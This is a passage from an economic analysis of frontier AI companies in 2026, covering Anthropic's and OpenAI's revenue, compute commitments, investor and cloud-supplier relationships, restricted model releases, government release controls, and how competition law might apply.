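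Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small number of customers. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and about 250 spent over $10 million. Sacra calculates that the 11,900 accounted for 74 per cent of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each, and that the five largest customers brought in about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months, or some $8.3 billion. If two of those five left, and they were of average size for the group, Anthropic would lose about $3.3 billion of nine-month revenue, several times its operating loss for that period. The five customers' share was lower in the third quarter, at 21 per cent.

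Large customers also have a reason to leave Anthropic, which now sells products that compete with theirs. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Anthropic may also have to turn some customers away. It estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue came from users who broke its rules, so stricter enforcement could cost it around $2 billion over nine months.

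Prices have held fairly well. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in use and other changes must have added about $6 billion, of which price cuts offset about a tenth.

Anthropic has also added more expensive models at the top of its range. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens. Its successor Sonnet 5.5 costs $2, but Fable 5.1, for the hardest work, costs $10. Customers can therefore pay less for an old level of quality while the average price falls slowly. This pricing works only as long as the best model is worth several times the price of the next one, and keeping that lead again requires research.

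### Metered revenue and fixed commitments

Anthropic's biggest weakness is that it has promised to pay more than its customers have promised to pay it. In the first nine months, metered use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79 per cent of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. Kahn puts the metered share at about 80 per cent for the first half. Many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A business that automated half its customer service with Claude would find it hard to stop overnight, but it could move simpler requests to a cheaper model within a week.

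Anthropic had committed to pay about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. Some of that money is due whether or not anyone uses the computers. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September. Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to earn, according to Sacra, up from the $10.8 billion that Kahn reports for June.

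| Source of money | $ billion | Compared with the $69.8 billion due |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted future revenue, September | 13.8 | At most 20% |
| A year's revenue at the third-quarter pace | 67.8 | 97% |
| Cash and short-term investments, September | 131.9 | 189% |
| Share sale in November | 81.3 | 116% |

The 20 per cent is an upper limit because Anthropic may earn some of the contracted revenue after the 12 months. At the third quarter's pace, the contracted revenue equals less than 11 weeks of sales. It grew by 28 per cent in that quarter while sales grew by 47 per cent, so customers' commitments shrank relative to their usage. Anthropic offers lower token prices to businesses that agree to a minimum spend over several years, but many evidently prefer not to commit.

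Anthropic could still get through next year without running out of money. If its sales stayed level, they would almost match the payments due, and it could use its savings to cover the shortfall as well as staff and other costs. Its November share sale added to those savings. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at a record $81.3 billion.

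The later years depend much more on growth. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That leaves $380.9 billion for the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030, or about $117 billion a year. To earn $1.72 in revenue for each dollar of compute, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need annual revenue of around $200 billion, three times its third-quarter pace. Revenue would have to grow about 50 per cent a year to reach that level by the middle of the period. It grew that much in a single quarter of 2026, but few businesses this large sustain 50 per cent annual growth for nearly three years.

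The $895.4 billion total is inexact. It includes about $213.8 billion in agreements that Anthropic could end or that would begin only if certain conditions were met. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

Anthropic makes large commitments to buy compute, even though its customers commit to little, partly because flexible compute is expensive. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half its compute bill, and told investors that this cost "significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. If the premium were 50 per cent (an illustrative figure, because Anthropic gave none), long contracts would have saved $1.7 billion and turned the operating loss into a profit of $1.1 billion. Long contracts raise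 the margin but leave Anthropic with idle computers if demand disappoints. Renting by the month reduces that risk because it matches the way customers buy.

At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic loses customers to its rivals if it has too little capacity, and may not earn enough to pay for it if it has too much. He said the company plans around a forecast near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects demand to be higher in about nine cases out of ten. That is prudent if the forecasts are good, but Anthropic's revenue growth has been so irregular, falling from 144 per cent in one quarter to 47 per cent in the next, that nobody can be very confident where the 10th percentile for 2030 lies.

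### OpenAI's losses and its flat autumn

OpenAI's figures come from leaks and investor briefings rather than published accounts. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It spent more than $2 for every dollar it received. Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion in the same quarter, though the two companies may adjust their results differently.

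Goldstein and Salib estimate that OpenAI covered the cost of serving its paying customers in 2025, and it probably still does. But its sales clearly don't cover the cost of its next model, and investors make up the difference.

OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) adds that the company's performance for the quarter was nearly 20 per cent below internal projections. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "rapidly growing". That can be consistent with level annualised revenue, because quarterly revenue can rise even while monthly sales are flat. Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion equals $40 billion a year, so monthly sales must have risen during the quarter to reach an annualised rate of nearly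 $50 billion in September. If they then stayed level until the end of December, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25 per cent more than in the third quarter.

OpenAI's new flagship models did not produce an immediate jump in sales. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* reports that a billing mistake by OpenAI had given most users a discount on the new models. When OpenAI fixed the mistake on 25 November, it told subscribers that they would reach their usage limits 40 per cent faster on GPT-6.2 Astra. Use that should have counted as 1.4 units had counted as 1, a discount of about 29 per cent. Subscribers whose allowance lasted longer had less reason to buy extra credits. But the mistake lasted little more than a week, so it explains hardly any of a two-month pause.

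The correction also shows why subscription prices are hard to track. A firm can raise the price of each task by reducing the allowance while keeping the monthly fee at $20.

### Gross and net revenue

In September, several news outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion. A person familiar with the matter then told Reuters that it was almost $50 billion (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*). Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that the difference came from how sales were counted, as the higher figure had been an attempt to use the same method as Anthropic.

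Anthropic and OpenAI account for some sales through cloud partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and the partner's $20 as an expense, while OpenAI, for certain partner sales, would record only $80 in revenue. If other costs come to $60, both would report a profit of $20, but Anthropic's margin would be 20 per cent and OpenAI's 25 per cent. US accounting rules permit both methods, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

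How OpenAI's sales are counted affects which company appears to lead. Anthropic's third-quarter sales correspond to $68 billion a year, and Sacra estimates that its pace had reached $80 billion by the end of October. That is a large lead if OpenAI's revenue is put at $50 billion, but a small one if its sales are counted in full, at $70 billion. Market shares based on revenue change accordingly. The choice hardly matters to whether a firm can support itself, because counting OpenAI's sales in full adds $20 billion to both its revenue and its costs, leaving its loss unchanged.

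### Subscriptions and advertising

OpenAI depends on consumers more than Anthropic does. If each of its 100 million or so paying users spent $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, about half its annualised revenue. Some plans cost less and others far more. Subscription revenue is steadier than revenue from metered use, because people tend to renew without thinking about it. But subscriptions are riskier for the seller when usage grows. If many subscribers take up personal agents, OpenAI has to tighten limits, sell extra credits or accept a thinner margin.

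Free users cost OpenAI money unless someone else pays for them. The company has begun testing ads in ChatGPT's free version and in Go, its cheap plan. About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT without paying. To cover the third quarter's adjusted loss, advertising alone would have to bring in roughly $10 per free user every quarter, after the cost of selling the ads. Many of these users live in countries where advertisers pay little, so ads shown to users in richer countries would have to bring in much more than $10 each.

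Advertising suits some uses of an assistant better than others. Someone who asks which running shoes to buy is worth money to a shoe company, and the answer costs little to produce, while someone who wants help with an essay is worth less to advertisers. Ads may also reduce users' trust in ChatGPT, and Anthropic has tried to exploit this with a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay ad-free.

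If advertising covered the cost of free use, it would replace investors' money with income from a business that other companies have run profitably for decades. But to make money from ChatGPT's large audience this way, OpenAI would have to compete for advertisers with Google and Meta in their strongest market.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta don't need AI sales to cover their AI costs. Google can pay for Gemini out of search advertising, and it designs its own AI chips, which may make running models cheaper. Meta can profit from AI without selling it, because advertisers spend more on Facebook and Instagram if a model writes or targets ads better. Meta planned to invest up to $65 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. To recover the full amount over five years, it would need $13 billion a year in additional profit, before running costs and interest.

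The conditions are hard to apply because AI earnings are mixed with those of older products. If Google adds Gemini to an office subscription and raises the price, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase is for Gemini.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers cover service costs | Yes, comfortably | Probably, for paying customers | Hard to separate |
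| Sales pay for the next model | Just about, in the third quarter | No | Other businesses can pay |
| Customers stay without a subsidy | Many do, but some buyers may be spending investors' money | Unknown for the eleven in twelve who use it free | Unknown where AI comes in a bundle |
| Prices hold | Mostly | Cuts of up to 80% on two models in July | Hard to separate |
| Promised payments match reliable income | Only if sales keep growing | Unknown | Supported by income from outside AI |

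Google and Meta could keep offering AI at a loss for longer than a company that sells little else. This gives them an advantage in a price war, although the losses would be a weakness if their AI business had to support itself. Their ability to absorb losses also makes their AI usage weaker evidence of demand, since an assistant with a billion users could lose money for years without anyone testing what those users would pay.

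### The AI Now Institute's case from 2025

In 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, described AI as an unproven technology with little market demand. It argued that the industry had no clear business model or path to profit, and that companies bought AI largely because they feared missing out. It thought OpenAI was unlikely to make money from ChatGPT's users.

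Demand was the weakest part of this argument. Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period a year later, and more than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT. Whatever the reasons for these purchases, it is no longer accurate to say there is "little market demand".

The claim about business models has held up better. OpenAI still loses more than it earns, and Anthropic came close to breaking even only in the year it promised to spend $900 billion. At least one frontier AI firm has a path to profit, which AI Now did not foresee, but that path depends on several more years of rapid growth.

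AI Now also argued that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would gain whatever happened to the developers, even if demand was strong. If computing power stayed scarce, they could charge for it, and if models became more efficient, their own costs would fall and use would grow. OpenAI also owed Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, which on the same terms would now be about $10 billion a year. Much of this has held up. Despite cheaper models, Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same period a year later. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, so a large part of what its customers pay goes to companies that also sell AI.

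AI Now went further, expecting models to become interchangeable and the advantage to pass to companies that control popular software and other routes to customers. Consumers' growing use of Gemini fits this prediction, but businesses have moved in nearly the opposite direction. Menlo estimates that Google's share of their metered spending has fallen, while the share going to Anthropic, which owns no office suite, search engine or phone system, has risen.

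Revenue doesn't show whether companies buy AI for fear of missing out, because a company that buys it to please its board pays the same price as one that saves money with it. The difference appears later, when each company decides whether to renew.

### Whether buyers get lasting value

Programming is the best place to look for lasting value because coding tools are among the largest business uses of AI and programmers leave detailed records of their work. Two studies from 2026 used such records and reached rather different results.

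*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, so by that measure, quality did not fall.

This is encouraging for sellers of AI, but the company had set a target for pull requests, which developers can meet by splitting one change into two. Reversals also reveal only the mistakes that somebody notices and undoes, so code that works but is hard to maintain can stay in place for years.

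Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. With the 180 per cent increase, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

One possible reason is that people still have to review code, test it and decide what to build. If those steps take as long as ever, writing code faster mainly lengthens the queue for them. Some of the additional work may also go into better releases rather than more of them, or into internal tools that nobody publishes, and companies may need a few years to reorganise around the new speed. The flat downloads are harder to explain, although people have limited time for new software, and a useful program can take users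 from another without raising the total.

The studies are compatible, since pull requests come early in the process and releases late. Releases are usually closer to what earns a buyer money. Whether a 30 per cent gain is enough depends on how much the buyer spends on AI. At October's rates, the median business in Ramp's data spends about $196 a year per employee. For a programmer who costs $200,000 a year, a productivity gain of 0.1 per cent would cover that. Among the top 1 per cent of spenders, the median is about $122,000 a year per employee, and the same programmer would have to produce 61 per cent more value to cover it. Doubled output would easily justify that expense, but a 30 per cent gain would recover only about half of it.

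This comparison is rough. Some of the heaviest spenders build AI into products they sell, so their bills cover more than staff tools, and a release can be worth far more or less than the average. But AI is so cheap for most customers that they have little reason to check whether it works. The heaviest spenders, who provide most of the leading firms' revenue in Ramp's data, do have good reason to check, and metered contracts let them adjust their spending within weeks.

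## Sources of power other than paying customers

If the biggest customers spent less on AI, the leading firms would lose income within weeks. They would still have cash already raised from investors, contracts for scarce chips, unreleased models that speed up their own research, and control over who gets their most capable systems. Some of these advantages would last longer in a slump than others.

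### Money raised ahead of revenue

Anthropic's savings in September and the proceeds of its November share sale total about $213 billion. If the company kept all of that money and had no sales, it could make its committed payments for a little over two years. If sales fell to half their third-quarter pace and stayed there, the money would last about three years. These estimates leave out staff and other costs, but they assume that Anthropic cancels none of the contracts it is free to end. Under the same conditions, a start-up with six months of cash would fail much sooner, even if customers liked its model just as much.

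Money that backers have only promised is less dependable than money they have already paid. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's stock market filing, Google bought about $10 billion of the company's shares under an agreement signed in March and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Google can defer part of that second sum if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses a target. Anthropic has usually beaten these targets, but if sales fell, the money could fail to arrive when the company needed it.

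Suppliers can also lend by accepting late payment. An Anthropic subsidiary leases computing equipment from the chip company Broadcom and can pay the rent with notes, or promises to pay later, instead of cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of these notes. The 9 per cent annual interest is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent grows to about $1.31 billion after three years. During what the contract calls a breach period, the rate on new notes is 13 per cent. The arrangement would let Anthropic keep using the chips through a year of weak sales but leave it with a larger debt.

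### Amazon as investor, supplier and reseller

Amazon finances Anthropic, rents it computers and sells its models. It had invested $8 billion by April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Amazon was adding $5 billion and might later add up to $20 billion. Zinner puts the later amount at up to $15 billion, which Amazon pays in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Unlike Google's promise, these installments don't depend on sales.

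Much more money flows from Anthropic to Amazon than the other way. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, partly on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. If it spends less, it must pay most or all of the difference. It can end the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

Amazon also earns money when it sells Anthropic's models, which more than 100,000 customers use through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, found that Anthropic pays fees to cloud companies on nearly half of its sales. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Amazon takes a 20% fee and receives a third of Anthropic's compute spending. Anthropic spent about $58 of every $100 in revenue on compute in the third quarter. At that rate, when a customer pays $100 through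 Bedrock, Amazon would receive $20 in fees and about $19 for compute, or $39 in all. Whatever the actual figures, Amazon earns money from each sale in both ways, and it also sells competing models of its own.

Growing sales also make Amazon's stake in Anthropic more valuable. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an advisory firm's comparison of company filings, found that Amazon values its stake at $238.7 billion. That is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, and about 18 times Amazon's announced investment of $13 billion. The valuation is uncertain, because Anthropic values some of the same securities $15.7 billion lower.

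This is circular financing, but even if Amazon invested everything it has promised, its $28 billion would cover only about a quarter of the $110 billion contract. Investors used to matter more. Zinner notes that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025, so customers could have paid for at most half of it. A year later compute took 55 per cent of revenue, so paying customers now cover most of that cost.

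Amazon has leverage over Anthropic as a creditor, not through votes. It holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, and when they fall due it can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. According to Anthropic, strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares with almost no voting rights, while a single share gives the founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Contracts also cap Amazon's ownership at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent, though each can waive its own cap.

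OpenAI has depended even more on one partner. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated that about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of compute.

### Whether the backers could afford a slump

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the minimum payments in Anthropic's November filing. Anthropic owes these to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's revenue, and the results vary widely.

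| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Ends | Yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | April 2036 | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | 2.1% |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | July 2033 | 4.1% |
| Akamai | About $11.6bn | After seven years | 39% |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | 63% (of its parent SpaceX) |

Amazon could lose Anthropic's business with little effect on its total sales. Its cloud division made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). But Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over the twelve months to September, mainly because of its investment in AI infrastructure. A year earlier, it had taken in $14.8 billion more than it spent. A general fall in demand for AI would leave it with many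 underused data centres and a less valuable stake in Anthropic.

Amazon would still have good reason to keep Anthropic in business. A bankrupt customer can't pay its contractual minimums, so lending Anthropic more or accepting later payment might cost Amazon less than enforcing the contract. A frontier firm would then survive without enough customers to justify it, as the explanation based on capital and suppliers predicts.

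SpaceXAI's position is weaker. Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all its capacity is available, which Anthropic expects this December. But after the first months of 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so the balance of power between them will shift with demand. If demand fell, Anthropic could drop this capacity first, depriving SpaceXAI, which competes with it through the Grok models, of much of its income. If demand rose, SpaceXAI could take the chips back for Grok.

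### Control of chips, cloud and distribution

While chips are scarce, their owners can influence which developers grow. A developer without enough computing capacity has to turn away existing customers. Anthropic acknowledged in April that rapid consumer growth had made its service less reliable at busy times. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes computing capacity as the factor most likely to decide who wins the AI race.

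This kind of power depends on demand, even though the cloud companies' own customers aren't necessarily the people using AI. If AI use fell by half, data centres would have idle chips, and their owners would have to cut prices to rent them out. This would quickly weaken the cloud companies' control over prices. They would still own the buildings, the power connections and, in Google's and Amazon's case, the chip designs, all of which would matter again once demand recovered.

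Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by running its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. Few entrants could use so many suppliers, because making one model run well on four kinds of chip takes engineers, and a small developer may get its best price by committing to a single supplier.

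Distribution is less one-sided. In April Claude was the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, so a cloud company that dropped it could have lost customers to the other two. When a cloud company brings in a sale, Anthropic pays it a fee but signs the contract directly with the customer. Anthropic therefore knows who the customer is and could try to keep their business if the partnership ended.

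### How a supplier can disadvantage rival applications

Many frontier firms sell applications that compete with the products of companies they supply with models. A maker of coding tools, for example, may buy access to Claude from Anthropic while competing with Anthropic's Claude Code for programmers. *The Inference Bottleneck* formally models how such a supplier can hold back its rivals without raising the price they pay.

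In the model, one supplier sells access to its AI model to several application developers and also runs an application itself. It first sets the price of access and the quality of service that each application receives, which covers speed, reliability, features and how much text the model accepts at once. The developers then decide whether to take part, how much to invest in their own products and what to charge. The quality that users see in an application is

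Q = αq + (1 − α)e

Here q is the supplier's quality of service, e is the developer's own effort, and α is the share of quality that comes from the AI model. Slower service directly worsens a rival's application. It also makes further investment less rewarding for the rival, so e falls.

Worse service for rivals sends some of their users to the supplier's application. It also drives some rivals away, and they stop paying for access. The model balances these effects to find the gap between the service that the supplier gives itself (q₀) and the service it gives a rival (q₁):

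q₀ − q₁ = (1/γ) × [αms₀(1 − s₀ + s₁) − pρη/q₁]

- γ measures how quickly the cost of service rises with its quality.
- m is the supplier's profit margin on its own application.
- s₀ and s₁ are the market shares of the supplier's application and of each rival's.
- p is the price of access, and ρ is the probability that a rival takes part.
- η measures how strongly rivals' participation responds to the quality of service.

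The first term in the brackets is the gain from taking users, and the second is the lost income from access. Suppose the supplier's application has half the market and each rival has a tenth, with α = 0.5, m = 2, γ = 0.3, p = 0.25, ρ = 0.8 and η = 0.5. The supplier then gives itself a service quality of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 and its rivals 0.5. If rivals responded twice as strongly to poor service and nothing else changed, they would get about 0.74, and if they responded two and a half times as strongly, the gap would disappear.

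So the result depends heavily on whether rivals can go elsewhere, which is the least developed part of the model. The model assumes a single supplier, although the paper counts three major ones for businesses in April 2026. The paper justifies this by arguing that many companies have built their products around one supplier's AI model and are tied to it in practice. It also acknowledges that software for switching between AI models weakens the incentive to discriminate. But the model doesn't include a competing supplier that might offer the rivals better service. Instead, η combines their ability to leave with every other reason they might drop out.

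At least 29 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, so many could probably move a simple application from one to the other. A coding agent whose developers have spent months adapting it to Claude would be harder to move, so it fits the assumption better. In a rough comparison of firms, the paper similarly rates Anthropic's incentive to discriminate as low in consumer products and higher in coding agents. It rates Google and OpenAI as facing the conditions that most favour discrimination. The comparison relies partly on the author's judgements, and the paper presents the results as a comparison of risks, not as estimates.

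Frontier firms' own coding agents took a rapidly growing share of spending in 2026. This could be because the firms gave rivals worse service or because their own products were better or cheaper, and the spending figures aren't enough to determine which. Comparing the same model's speed and error rates inside and outside its supplier's own application would provide much better evidence.

A slump could give a supplier reason to treat rivals better or worse. If it had idle chips, it would be reluctant to lose the income from selling them access, so it might treat them better. But it might also want their users more than before, especially if its own application still made a good profit.

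### Computing power used for research

Frontier firms also keep much of their computing power for themselves. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and that the company estimated less than a third was for serving customers. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers, about 27 per cent of the bill, is consistent with that estimate.

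A fall in demand could increase research at first. Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not customers use the chips, so it could use idle chips for experiments. If customers' share of compute fell from 27 to 13.5 per cent and all other compute already went to research, research compute would rise by about 18 per cent. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, with its assumed exponents, that would yield about 8 per cent more progress from the same staff. The effect would last only as long as the company could pay its suppliers, but AI research can advance a lot in two years.

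In a slump, frontier firms might find it harder to keep their researchers than their chips. They pay their staff partly in shares, which would lose value. A researcher whose shares had fallen by 70 per cent would have more reason to join Google or start a company.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The leading firms can use their own models to build better ones. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the ratings would have to be very wrong for there to have been no rise at all.

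METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI that helps with the research. The result may not extend to vaguer work, such as choosing which problem to study.

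Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions make the estimate harder for outsiders to judge. They also suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows something about research methods that its competitors don't.

A developer can gain a research advantage from a model without selling it. Suppose a new model makes research 20 per cent faster, and its developer uses it for four months before anyone else can buy it. The developer gains a little over three weeks of progress, and can gain again with the next model. A longer delay increases the head start but gives up more revenue.

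Competitors limit this advantage by also using their unreleased models to speed up their work. If all frontier firms double their speed, they keep their positions relative to each other but move further ahead of companies that have to wait for the public release. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic warned investors it will lose without such a speed-up, which suggests that it doesn't regard its present lead as safe. But matching the leaders' spending might no longer be enough for a newcomer that couldn't also match their internal tools.

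### Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it could hack computer systems. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Everyone else could buy the weaker Claude Opus 4.7.

There was a real security reason for this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A hacker with such a model could do a lot of damage before software companies fixed their products.

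The restriction could still affect competition. If one security company has the best model and its competitor doesn't, the first can offer a better service no matter how well the second is run. *The Inference Bottleneck* extends its formal model to this case, with variables for the difference in capability between the two versions and how exclusive the partners' access is. It argues that the resulting profits last longer than those from slow service, because competition among ordinary models doesn't erode them. The OECD warns that selective access can favour large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance.

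The difference didn't last long. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so ordinary customers didn't get everything the selected organisations had. Two months may be enough to win a few security contracts, but probably not to reshape an industry. A firm that gave only its partners access to its best model for a year or more would be a greater concern.

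A frontier firm's power to choose its partners would survive a fall in ordinary sales, because a bank will care about a model that can break into its systems whatever other customers are buying. The firm would lose it once a rival offered an equally capable model to everyone. Rivals that catch up are the main check on this power, but that check may be unwelcome if the capability is dangerous.

### Government control of releases

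The US government has some control over whether and how widely AI firms offer their models. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government's actions amount to licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework works.

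The order stopped one of the most powerful AI companies in the world from selling its best products for nearly three weeks, and neither its customers' preferences nor its cash could prevent that. A firm whose power came from political influence alone would presumably have avoided the order.

Government control can nevertheless protect leading firms from newcomers. If a model stays on the OECD's frontier of price and quality for four months, a 30-day delay takes up a quarter of the period when it sells best. A company with many products and a legal department can absorb the delay, but a start-up with one model might run out of money. Officials may also find it easier to deal with a few familiar companies. The OECD lists lobbying and conflicts of interest among the risks to competition, because large integrated firms could shape the rules in their favour.

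So far, the evidence that government intervention limits these firms is stronger than the evidence that it protects them. The known interventions affected Anthropic and OpenAI, and no public record shows how a small developer would fare. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because a company can't prepare for conditions it can't read. The government's interest in dangerous capabilities doesn't depend on sales, so its control would probably survive a commercial slump.

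### Whether a bust would make the leaders bigger

Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals in a bust unless regulators act first. This could happen partly because, as the OECD suggests, a small number of integrated firms with their own AI infrastructure may cope better than smaller rivals when energy costs rise or financing tightens. Google could keep Gemini running with income from search. A developer that relied on new investment every year would have to find a buyer, and the likely bidders would be companies with income from outside AI. Something similar happened during the boom, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024.

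There is a good case for the opposite result, because company failures would make chips cheaper for entrants to rent and researchers easier for them to hire. If chip rents halved, the $140 million training run estimated earlier would cost $70 million.

Cheaper chips could offset much of the fall in demand. In the earlier calculation, revenue of $100 billion supported four firms, each with a margin of 60 per cent and a fixed cost of $15 billion. If revenue halved and nothing else changed, the market could support only two. If $10 billion of each firm's fixed cost were compute and chip rents also halved, the fixed cost would fall to $10 billion and the market could support three. If compute also made up all of the firms' variable costs and they kept those savings too, margins would rise to 80 per cent and the market could support four again.

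If a bust lowered chip rents, entrants might even have lower costs than some of today's leaders. Anthropic signed long contracts to secure chips when they were scarce, and it would still owe the minimum payments. A newcomer could rent the same kind of chip at the new, lower price.

But most of the freed chips would go back to their owners. If Anthropic stopped using its capacity at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, those three companies would decide what to do with it, and all three sell competing models. They would want to rent it to anyone who could pay, unless they preferred to use the chips for their own research or expected prices to recover. Failed developers that owned their chips would have to sell them, and entrants could bid, but they would be competing with richer companies just after investors had lost a great deal of money on AI.

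The same applies to researchers. Some would start companies, as they have throughout the boom, but xAI's rise to third place within 17 months took a lot of capital as well as talent. Cheap chips and available staff would most help entrants building models a year or so behind the frontier, who need millions of dollars rather than billions.

Wheeler's prediction is therefore more convincing for the frontier than for AI models in general. It also fits some leading firms better than others. In the third quarter, OpenAI spent more than twice what it took in, so it could be one of the companies that others absorb. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would be more likely buyers, even though they are not the leading sellers of AI to businesses.

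## How competition law treats firms that customers prefer

A frontier firm does not break competition law just by having more money, chips or customers than its rivals. Under US law, a firm is liable for monopolisation only if it has monopoly power in some market and has acquired or kept that power by excluding rivals. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished such exclusion from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell had 87 per cent of the national market for a type of monitored alarm service, and it lost because it had built that share partly through acquisitions and restrictive agreements.

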